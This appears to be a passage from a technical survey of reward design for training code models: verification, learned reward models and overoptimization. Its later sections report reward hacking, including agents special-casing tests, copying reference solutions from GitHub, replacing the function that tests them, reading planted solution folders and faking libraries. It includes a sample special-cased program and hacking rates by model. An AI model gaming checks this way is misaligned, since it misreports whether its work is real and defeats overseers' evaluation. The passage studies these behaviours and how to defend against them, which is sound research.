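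The size of the gap is still puzzling. Ma and colleagues attribute it to groups in which every attempt fails, where only partial credit gives a signal. But the untrained model solved about two-thirds of the programs in both tasks, and partial credit added only 1.5 points in the second. The explanation may be right, since tasks with similar average success rates can have different numbers of these groups, but checking it would require a count for each task. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% on the first task and 95.4% on the second without this training.

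Some of what the model learned carried over to another verifier. On a set of Rust problems checked with Verus, which it had not seen in training, its success rate at writing code and proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### Smaller goals and larger programs

A Lean proof consists of explicit steps, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved. It can therefore check a single line of a proof, which is rarely possible for a line of ordinary code. A large theorem can also be split into subgoals with separate proofs, and the share of subgoals proved could serve as a dense reward.

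Such a reward needs the same protection as the obligation ratio. If the policy chooses its own subgoals, it can add nine trivial statements to one hard one and earn 0.9 without proving the hard one. Fixing the subgoals in advance prevents this, but it favours one route to the proof.

Tan used subgoals in Lean to guide proof search, without training the model on them. The full system, which also revised failed proofs, solved 69.2% of a small pilot set, compared with 46.2% for repeatedly repairing a whole proof. This suggests that subgoals divide the problem usefully, but it doesn't show that they would make a good reward.

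For large projects, the proof may cover a simplified model of the program. Ma and colleagues also used 500 bug reports from real Python projects, each paired with a small verifiable program that captures the behaviour the fix should produce. Their trained policy verified 100% of the held-out programs of this kind, up from 56.3%. These proofs don't cover the project's own code, so in a further experiment they also had the policy write the actual fix, which they checked with the project's hidden tests.

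The reward in that experiment included partial credit for those tests. The share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% when the proof-writing model assisted. Without that model, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the paper found no reliable upward trend.

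## Comparison with learned reward models and human preferences

A fixed check can enforce only what someone has written as a test, a rule or a specification. Programmers also care whether code is easy to read and change, and whether it does what the person asked for. A learned reward model can score these qualities because it learns from example judgments. Its scores are dense, since two programs rarely get the same score. But no fixed check confirms these scores, and a policy can learn to raise them without writing better code.

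### What passing tests leaves out

Both of these functions correctly count the positive numbers in a list:

```
# Version A
def count_pos(xs):
    return sum(x > 0 for x in xs)

# Version B
def count_pos(xs):
    return len(xs) - len([x for x in xs if not x > 0])
```

Versions A and B both pass all four tests, so a test-based reward can't distinguish between them. Most programmers would rather maintain version A, because version B makes the reader work out a double negative. In a large project, a change can also pass every test while duplicating existing code or ignoring the project's conventions. Masud and colleagues list usefulness, readability and quality of reasoning among the qualities preference rewards can cover.

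Code can pass its tests and still be far from acceptable to a project's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined changes written by AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result is better evidence of what the tests miss than of what agents can achieve.

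The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the same question of whether a maintainer would merge the model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests that the model can't see with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover the program's behaviour, damage to existing features, build and style problems, and the project's conventions.

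Fixed checks could cover some of these criteria. A build either succeeds or fails, and a linter can detect many style problems. It is harder to write a rule for whether a change suits a project's design, so a person or a model has to judge that. Reinforcement learning may need scores for many thousands of programs, so the judge is usually a model.

### Learning a score from pairs of programs

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give each a consistent grade. The reward models in RLHF therefore usually learn from pairs. The standard formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives programs A and B the scores s_A and s_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

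P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

Suppose a person prefers version A above, and the reward model currently scores it 1.2 and version B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance of preferring A is 69% and the loss is 0.37. The update raises A's score and lowers B's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 31%, the loss 1.17 and the strength 0.69. Updates are therefore strongest for the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

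Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both would change neither the prediction nor the loss, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that a program is correct, or even good. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant added to the scores of all programs for one problem. In PPO, the value model has to learn the level of the scores instead.

The labels are also only as good as the people or models that supply them. Someone who skims version B next to the faulty six-line `count_pos` might well choose the faulty one because it is easier to follow. A reward model trained on many such choices would reward tidiness over correctness.

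### Why a higher score can mean a worse program

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference. If the better programs in its training pairs usually had more comments, the model might give higher scores for the comments themselves. A policy trained on those scores would probably improve at first, but after it had made the easy improvements, adding comments could become the simplest way to raise its score.

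Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using general instructions rather than programming problems. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score roughly followed this formula:

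gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which a drift penalty usually limits. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5 and is almost zero by d = 12. More preference data and larger reward models generally improved the results.

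Zeng and colleagues introduced AceCodeRM-7B, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in *AceCoder* (2025). They trained it on pairs of programs to prefer the one that passed more of a set of generated tests, so its preferences are predictions of test results rather than of human taste.

Wang and colleagues compared VeRPO, their method for weighting tests, with GRPO trained on scores from AceCodeRM, a learned reward model. Both used the same policy, training problems and main settings. With one attempt per problem, VeRPO scored 2.18 percentage points higher on average across six benchmarks. VeRPO beat GRPO with the pass/fail reward by only 1.26 points, so the pass/fail reward also beat the learned one, by about 0.9 points.

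With up to four attempts per rollout, training with the reward model AceCodeRM collapsed after about 190 steps. The share of tests that the policy passed had not clearly risen before then. Training with VeRPO and with the outcome reward remained stable. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward model's unreliable scores for programs unlike those it had learned from.

However, the shared settings put the learned reward at a disadvantage. None of the runs used a drift penalty, which matters more when a learned model supplies the reward than when tests do. AceCodeRM might have lasted longer with one. The experiment supports using tests rather than this reward model under these settings, but it doesn't show how well a carefully regularized learned reward would do.

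### Other comparisons with the same policy

Three more studies change the reward but keep the same starting policy. As with AceCodeRM, the judgments come from tests or a language model, so none of the studies directly measures the value of human preferences.

Ye and colleagues compared PRLCoder's line-level PRM with reward models for whole programs. They trained one whole-program model on preferences, sampling several programs for each problem and having a teacher model, instead of human annotators, rank them by quality. They trained another on the PRM's data, which they had made by altering lines of correct solutions. They then used PPO to train the same 770-million-parameter policy with each reward model.

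| Reward model | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@80 | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 18.0% | 60.3% | 12.5% | 38.0% |
| Whole program, teacher's preferences | 18.2% | 62.0% | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Whole program, altered-line data | 20.1% | 57.9% | 13.2% | 40.1% |
| Each line, altered-line data | 18.7% | 63.8% | 13.6% | 41.8% |

The PRM scored slightly higher than the preference-based model in every column. At pass@80 on MBPP, the difference was about two problems out of 100. At pass@1, the PRM scored below the other whole-program model by one or two problems.

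That whole-program model raised pass@1 on MBPP but lowered pass@80. This can happen when a policy becomes more reliable on problems it already solves but tries fewer approaches to the rest. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that the model was too strongly influenced by the incorrect code in its training data and so misjudged correct programs. A rise in pass@100 on HumanEval casts doubt on both explanations.

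The PRM and the preference-based model differ in where the reward falls, but they also learned from different programs and different labels. The two models trained on altered lines are more closely matched, and which one is better depends on whether results are judged on one attempt or 80.

Kumar and colleagues provide clearer evidence against using a language model as the judge. They trained one policy with a teacher model's critique as its reward and compared it with GRPO and with EGCA, which uses execution traces to determine where the reward applies.

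| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| Teacher's critique as reward | 76.3% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with test results | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| EGCA | 82.1% | 68.9% |

The critique left the policy about four problems worse on HumanEval than before training. EGCA also relies on a language model, which writes the constraints on each solution and finds the point where a failing program goes wrong. But the tests, not the model, determine the reward, except that a program that breaks a constraint gets 0. A mistake by the model can therefore deny a correct program its reward or put the penalty on the wrong lines, but it can't give a failing program the reward for a full pass. EGCA's 5.8-point lead may come partly from its added constraints, so this difference in roles may not explain all of it.

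Preferences can also be useful when they come from execution. *BoostAPR* uses execution to score its training patches. The reward model can be trained by regression to predict those scores, or on pairs of patches to predict only which one scored higher. If two patches score 0.9 and 0.3, regression pushes the predictions towards those values, whereas the pairwise loss is the same for predictions of 5.9 and 5.3 as for 0.9 and 0.3.

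Combining both objectives produced a policy that fixed 40.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.2% for regression alone and 38.8% for pairwise training alone. According to the paper, this is because regression is sensitive to noise, while pairwise training can produce scores on a scale unsuitable for PPO. The differences of eight to ten bugs out of 500 are larger than the variation between three runs of the full method (±0.5 points), but the paper gives no such range for either objective alone.

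*BoostAPR*'s reward model also worked best without the request. The policy fixed 40.7% of the bugs when the reward model received only the patch, 39.4% when it also received the bug description and 38.9% when it received the full context. With more context, the model may learn to recognize easy bugs instead of good patches, much as Dai and colleagues' PRM could lower its error by recognizing hard problems. But a model that receives only the patch can't judge whether the patch does what the user asked, and making that judgment is one of the main reasons to use a learned reward model.

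### Scoring the reasoning behind correct programs

It is safer to apply a learned score only to programs that pass their tests. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that scores the reasoning a policy writes before its code. There is no fixed check for good reasoning, and a correct program can follow from a flawed explanation.

The reward model learns from pairs that a 32-billion-parameter language model creates. The language model writes reasoning for a problem, then produces an improved version, for example by removing a redundant step, and a degraded version, for example by inserting a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learns to rank the improved version above the original and the original above the degraded one, using the Bradley-Terry formula. This takes no human labels, but the standard for better reasoning comes from the language model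 that generates the pairs.

During training, every correctly formatted answer earns 1 point, and a program that passes all its tests earns another. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, counts only if the program passes every test. Fan and colleagues compared this hard gate with two looser rules, one that always adds the reasoning score and one that multiplies it by the program's pass rate. The table applies the three rules to the faulty `count_pos`, which passes three of four tests, and to two correct programs. The reasoning scores in the table are invented.

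| Program | Reasoning score | Always added | Multiplied by pass rate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty `count_pos` | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.68 | 1.0 |
| Correct, weak reasoning | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Correct, good reasoning | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When the reasoning score always counts, a policy can gain nearly as much from raising that score as from solving the problem. In the experiment, the average reasoning score approached 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same kind of over-optimization, but here the lack of progress was measured on a real programming benchmark. Multiplying the reasoning score by the pass rate also gave worse results than the hard gate. With the gate, the reasoning score rose gradually and benchmark performance improved with it.

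If all programs in a group pass, ReCode uses differences in their reasoning to give them different advantages, which helps the policy learn from problems it has already solved. If all of them fail, the gate removes the reasoning score and the group still gives no signal. Partial credit based on the test pass rate, by contrast, mainly distinguishes between failures.

That benefit carries a risk if training divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does. If four correct programs have reasoning scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34. The top value is almost as large as the +1.73 that a program gets for being the only one of four to pass. A trivial difference in a learned score could then affect the policy nearly as much as the difference between passing and failing.

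The reward model's limited accuracy makes this a practical concern. Fan and colleagues tested it on 219 pairs of reasoning from LiveCodeBench problems, which GPT-4o had filtered and two people had checked. It chose the better reasoning in 62.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When half of the training pairs came from a different generating model, accuracy fell to 55.3%. The test pairs came from the same model as the original training pairs, so part of the 62.6% may reflect familiarity with that model's style. But accuracy also fell on other tests, so this familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

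Even so, training with this reward model improved the policy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model averaged 50.4% over nine scores from four benchmark families before training, 54.9% after GRPO and 58.5% after ReCode. The same reward model helped Qwen3-4B, which reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench with ReCode and 32.5% with GRPO. A weak reward model can apparently be useful when tests have already determined whether the program is correct.

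ReCode also seems to complement graded execution rewards. After 400 steps, a policy trained on CodeRL's four grades scored 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, one trained with ReCode scored 25.3%, and one trained with both scored 27.1%. In their survey, Masud and colleagues also recommend using execution as the main reward and, where possible, applying preferences only to correct programs.

### Judging web pages against a list of requirements

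An interactive web page may have no complete set of tests to act as a gate, so *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* uses a list of requirements instead. People set the general principles and priorities, and a language model turns each request into specific requirements, such as a panel that opens after a click. The policy receives the expanded request that the list is based on, so the judge shouldn't penalize it for expectations missing from its input.

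A language model then judges the page. A page with an invalid format or errors in its source code earns 0, and one that would fail when run earns 0.1. Any other page earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it violates and how badly. The judge also marks the code that probably caused each violation, and the training software extends the marks to related code. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that depends on these marks and on how the page compares with the rest of its group.

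| Code | Weight on a below-average page | Weight on any other page |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a likely cause | 3 | 1 |
| Related to a likely cause | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1.2 |

If a page has an advantage of −0.5, the suspect code gets −1.5 and unrelated code gets −0.5. If the advantage is +0.5, the suspect code gets +0.5 and unrelated code gets +0.6, so the update still makes the suspect code more likely, but less so than the unrelated code. When a failing program outscores its group, EGCA instead reinforces the mistake more than the other code, because it puts the whole positive advantage on the mistake.

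The policy was a version of Ling-3.0-Flash already trained on example pages. The table gives its average pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small web applications.

| Reinforcement learning | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.85% |
| 1 if the page meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, suspect code always penalized | 37.00% |
| Graded reward with the weights above | 41.25% |

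The graded reward added 6 points over the all-or-nothing one, and the token weights added another 8.25. The second gain is much larger than what EGCA or *BoostAPR* gained from locating faults in Python. But the weights also make the updates larger. If a fifth of the code on a below-average page has a weight of 3 and the rest has a weight of 1, the total penalty grows by 40%. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen code would show how much of the gain depends on finding the right place. Kumar and colleagues included a similar control, but the web experiment did not.

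The judge also predicts a page's behavior from its source code. Wang, Liu and colleagues' system for web games at least clicks and types in a real browser before a model judges the result. A judge that only reads the code can miss a fault that appears only when the page runs, or report one that doesn't exist. The requirements focus the judge on what the user asked for, but they don't make its verdicts verifiable.

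### Predicting test results without running them

Some learned models replace an automatic check because the check is slow. Bruches and colleagues built RM-RF to evaluate new unit tests rather than programs. It reads the source code, the existing tests and one proposed test, then predicts whether the tests will still run successfully, whether they will cover more of the code, and whether they will catch more deliberately inserted bugs. Running the tests can determine all three exactly, and the researchers used this method to label their 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go.

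Predicting with a model is much faster than building the projects and running the tests, but less accurate. A model with 22 billion parameters made all its predictions in under three hours, while building and testing took several days. The best model, with 7 billion parameters, reached an average F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. On a separate set of newer projects, the scores for individual predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

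The predictions look better when averaged over all three languages. Bruches and colleagues counted a generated test as useful if it ran correctly and improved coverage or bug detection. The table compares the true share of GPT-5's tests that were useful with RM-RF's estimate.

| Language | Measured by running the tests | Predicted by RM-RF |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
| Python | 19% | 28% |
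| All | 36% | 33% |

The overall estimate is off by only 3 points because a large underestimate for Go offsets overestimates for Java and Python. These errors would not cancel out for a policy rewarded by RM-RF, because each test it wrote would get its own, possibly wrong, score. In Java, the predicted share of useful tests was almost four times the true share, so the policy could be rewarded for many useless tests.

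Bruches and colleagues suggest using RM-RF as a reward but have not tried it in reinforcement learning. RM-RF could instead screen proposed tests, so that the training software runs only the tests RM-RF accepts. Running these tests would expose any useless ones, but useful tests that RM-RF wrongly rejected would be lost. The time saved would depend on how many tests it rejected.

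## How models exploit automatic checks

Running the tests avoids the prediction errors of a model such as RM-RF, but test results are still only indirect evidence that a program does its task. The training software can therefore compute a reward correctly and still give it to a program that doesn't work.

An automatic check can fail in three ways. The tests may accept a wrong program, they may reject a correct one, or the model may be able to access the answer or alter the check. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, adding missing tests helps catch wrong programs, while cutting off internet access keeps the model from downloading a published solution.

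### Wrong programs that pass

This version of `count_pos` passes all four tests without counting anything:

```
1  def count_pos(xs):
2      if xs == [3, -1, 2]:
3          return 2
4      if xs == [0, 5]:
5          return 1
6      return 0
```

The other two lists, `[-4, -7]` and `[]`, need no special case because their answer is 0. The program gets an outcome reward of 1 and a pass rate of 1, but it returns 0 for `[7]`. Writing the answers to particular tests into a program is called *special-casing*. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, counts a program as a hack if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed values that pass them but would not generalize.

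A policy can special-case only inputs it has access to, through examples in the prompt or test files it can open. But it can also exploit patterns in the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes "heuristic" programs, some of which solve small inputs by trying every possibility and return a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones. On 145 hard contest problems, 20.7% of the programs from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the older model Sonnet 4, were heuristic. Most of these failed the visible tests, but three passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

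Wrong programs also pass by accident. For example, `count_pos` with `>=` would pass if the tests didn't include `[0, 5]`. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new cache but tested only its error handling, so a cache that stores nothing would pass. Formal verification has the same weakness when a specification is too easy to satisfy.

The difference between an accident and a hack matters when researchers measure hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 large tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. Every frontier agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

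The benchmark uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but the gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code. Features that work separately and fail together are also an ordinary bug in large programs, and *Countdown-Code* warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones does not by itself prove hacking. The cause makes little difference during training, because the update reinforces buggy code that happens to pass the visible tests as strongly as it reinforces a deliberate trick.

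### Correct programs that fail

Tests also reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

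| Fault in the problem | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation detail | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

The audit covered only problems that o3 had difficulty solving, and faulty tests are one reason a problem is difficult, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, and the audit did not check for faults in problems outside its sample.

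In one of these problems, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A correct fix that names the function differently fails as soon as the test file loads. A pass-rate reward doesn't help, because none of the tests in that file can run.

Suppose four rollouts all fix this bug, but only one uses the required name. That one gets an advantage of +0.75, and the other three, which are equally good, get −0.25 each. The update trains the policy to guess or recall names. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details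 of the problem statements.

Tests that wrongly reject correct code also seem to encourage special-casing. In *EvilGenie*, nine contest problems had tests that accepted only one of several valid outputs or broke the problem's rules. The table compares them with the 145 ordinary problems.

| Agent | Special-casing on ordinary problems | Special-casing on faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
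| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems is a small sample, but the contrast is large for all three agents and easy to explain. The expected output for some of these problems is arbitrary, so a program can hardly pass unless it special-cases the tests or the agent alters them.

The problem persisted in the replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI had recommended it but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 tasks. About half of these had defects in the grading software or the environment. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated, and only 34 had tests that were too weak.

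Weak tests may be more common than that last number suggests, because a wrong program that passes looks like a success and doesn't draw attention to the test the way a strong model's failure does. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review that relied more on AI agents.

### Reaching the answer or the check

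A coding agent usually works inside a complete software environment, where it can run commands and open files. If the published fix is in that environment or reachable over the internet, the agent can copy it. If the grading software also runs there, the agent may be able to change it.

Many environments have checks that a model can pass without solving the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for agents. Three frontier models were told to pass without solving the task and had no access to the check's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model decided which passes were hacks, and a manual review of 49 of the affected tasks found no false alarms. The dataset *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains the same number of exploits from 1,860 tasks but lists only 331 tasks as hackable. The audit measures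 what models can do when told to cheat.

Models also use these openings without being asked. While Dan and colleagues were repairing their benchmark, a frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it apparently didn't need to copy on about two-thirds of the tasks.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to exploit a loophole routinely. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where a program could replace the function that tested it. The prompt contained no hint of this loophole. The model learned to exploit it in all ten training runs on the standard problems, and programs that did so came to outnumber correct ones.

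### What finer rewards change

A denser reward can weaken the incentive to take a shortcut by giving genuine attempts some credit. Suppose the special-cased program is grouped with three failing programs from the earlier pass-rate example.

| Program | Outcome reward | Advantage | Pass rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.375 |
| `count_pos` with `>=` | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
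| Always returns 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Returns the list's length | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.375 |

Using the pass rate as the reward halves the special-cased program's advantage and makes the near miss's advantage positive. If training divides advantages by the standard deviation, the special-cased program's advantage falls less, from +1.73 to +1.34. In both cases it remains the most strongly reinforced program in the group.

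Partial credit also rewards incomplete shortcuts. A function that always returns 0 has a pass rate of 0.5. Adding the answer for `[3, -1, 2]` raises it to 0.75, and adding the answer for `[0, 5]` raises it to 1. The outcome reward would stay at 0 until the last step. With 100 tests, a policy is unlikely to write all the special cases by chance, but a pass-rate reward would increase with each one it added.

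Finer scores can't correct for flaws in the tests they come from. Every line of the special-cased program would probably get the prefix label +1, because the policy could still complete each prefix into a program that passes. EGCA would spread the program's positive advantage evenly over its tokens, as it does for any program that passes every test. BoostAPR's allocator would learn from a special-cased patch that all its edits were good.

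Adding a check from another source can help. When a policy wrote empty programs to satisfy a security analyser, adding a test score helped because a program then had to pass both checks to earn the full reward. But each new score can also introduce its own weakness. For example, policies exploited line scores by padding their answers.

Wong and colleagues trained the model in the same coding environment with either a single reward for passing all tests or a reward in proportion to the tests passed. Hacking became dominant slightly later with the denser reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end, the amount of hacking was about the same, and the denser reward produced only a slightly higher share of correct programs.

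The delay fits the calculation above. The model discovered the trick about as early with both rewards, but the first 50 hacks had a lower average advantage under the denser reward, probably because partial credit raised the mean of each group. So the trick took longer to spread. The experiment covers only one small model and one exploit, which earns full marks at once. It doesn't show what happens with special-casing, where partial credit can also help the policy build the shortcut.

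No comparable experiment appears to exist for line-level rewards. Dai et al. and Kumar et al. report how many benchmark problems their policies solved, but those counts don't show how many of the programs that passed during training were hacks.

Denser rewards also caused a different failure. In two of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model's answers suddenly grew to the length limit and became useless. One of the two environments had no loophole, so the model was not exploiting the tests. The paper's main explanation is that some partly correct answers got a more negative advantage than the long, useless ones, so training favoured the useless ones by comparison. No run with a single pass/fail reward and no penalty for detected hacks failed this way.

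Easier problems did more to prevent hacking than denser rewards. When the model could solve 49% of the problems before training instead of 20%, it learned to hack in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and hacking became dominant about 70 steps later on average. Training twice as long on the easier problems made almost no difference, so they did not simply delay the hacking. Easier problems likely helped because genuine solutions already earned full reward often enough to compete with the trick.

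### How often finished models take a shortcut

Researchers also measure hacking after training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests inside each of 89 terminal tasks. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so no person or model had to judge the agent's intentions. The table shows how often each model opened the files under five versions of the prompt.

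| Model | No instruction | Avoid hacking | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

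The rates in the first column could overstate or understate cheating. A note in the folder describes its contents but does not forbid anyone to open it, and opening a file counts even if the agent does not use it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to start again without them. But the software records only this kind of shortcut, so an agent that cheated in another way would count as clean.

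*ImpossibleBench* (2025) also removes the doubt about intentions, by using tests that contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by violating the description. GPT-5 passed this way on 54.0% of one set of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, although the researchers had worded the prompt to discourage cheating. When Roth and colleagues ran the benchmark with four newer models (the ones in the table except Gemini), each cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

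The same four models hacked at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie*, where most problems have a genuine solution that the tests accept. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 hacking most often of the four when the answers were in a folder and least often when the tests contradicted the description. A single hacking rate for a model therefore means little without details of how the test was designed.

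Task difficulty also affects how often models hack. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on tasks that took models longer to solve. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Some started with the project's version history and then searched the rest of the file system.

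Gui argues that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that did leak the answer. Searching where nothing can be found looks like a habit, and the experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that training can create such a habit. But observing finished models can't establish which part of their training caused it.

### Better tests and sealed environments

Hidden tests are the simplest defence against special-casing, because a policy can't copy inputs it has never seen. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, no special-cased program passed the hidden tests of an ordinary problem. Judging by the reported percentages, nine programs passed the visible tests of these problems but failed a hidden one. Two were special-cased, three were heuristic, and four were genuine attempts that missed a case or ran too slowly. Failing a hidden test is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but hidden tests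 still work well as a reward, since none of the nine programs deserved full marks.

Tests catch only the errors they cover; for example, the three heuristic programs passed every test. Generating more tests improves coverage, but some of the new tests may be invalid, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on small partial credit, and an invalid test can reject a correct program.

To find tests that reject correct work, someone has to solve the task without knowing the expected solution. Dan and colleagues used this check on every instruction they repaired after an audit had flagged it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from the repaired instruction, and they accepted the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. Reviewing the flagged tasks took 23 engineers 404 hours, which would be hard to repeat for the tens of thousands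 of problems in a training set.

Isolating the agent helps prevent copying and tampering. Dan and colleagues allow an agent to contact only the server that runs its model, then copy its changes into a fresh environment for grading. When the network was open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs. When agents couldn't download a software library, a few made a fake one outside the files they were submitting. Their programs passed in their own environments but failed in the fresh ones. A fake library inside the submitted changes would survive the transfer, so the researchers also inspect those changes.

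The effect on scores can be large. The coding company Cursor reported that removing version history and restricting internet access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and the score of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cheating may not explain the whole drop, since an agent without internet access also loses legitimate documentation.

### Instructions and gates

Telling a model not to cheat can work better than cutting off its network access, at least once training is over. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 300 bugs in nine programming languages, with and without network access. In half of the runs, they told the model to write an original solution without using published fixes, later versions of the code or memorized code. Three language models read each run and voted on whether the tested model had taken a shortcut.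 The table gives the range across the three tested models.

| Condition | Tried a shortcut | Solved with a shortcut | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, usual prompt | 61–90% | 36–72% | 81–90% |
| No network, usual prompt | 59–91% | 15–26% | 71–77% |
| Network, with instruction | 10–14% | 3–6% | 73–77% |
| No network, with instruction | 9–14% | 3–7% | 73–79% |

Without network access, models tried shortcuts no less often, but the shortcuts succeeded less often. Some of the remaining shortcuts relied on solutions memorized in training, which isolating the environment can't prevent. The instruction reduced both attempted and successful shortcuts, and without network access it changed the total share of bugs solved by no more than about two percentage points. Some of the apparent improvement may come from shortcuts the judges couldn't detect, since a model told not to use memorized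 code might still use it without mentioning it.

The effect of telling a model not to hack depends on the wording. In the folder experiment, a general request to avoid hacking roughly halved the hacking rate for four models and raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the forbidden files reduced the rate much further, but developers can name only the shortcuts they already know about. Even when told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned that running a file from it might be allowed.

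Both experiments tested finished models. During reinforcement learning, an instruction does not change the reward, so a rollout that ignores it and passes the tests still gets a positive advantage. Enough such rollouts could teach the policy to ignore the instruction. Training therefore depends more on good tests and isolation than these results suggest.

Another safeguard is to count a secondary score only when a program passes the full test suite. ReCode used this rule, and it worked better than looser ones.

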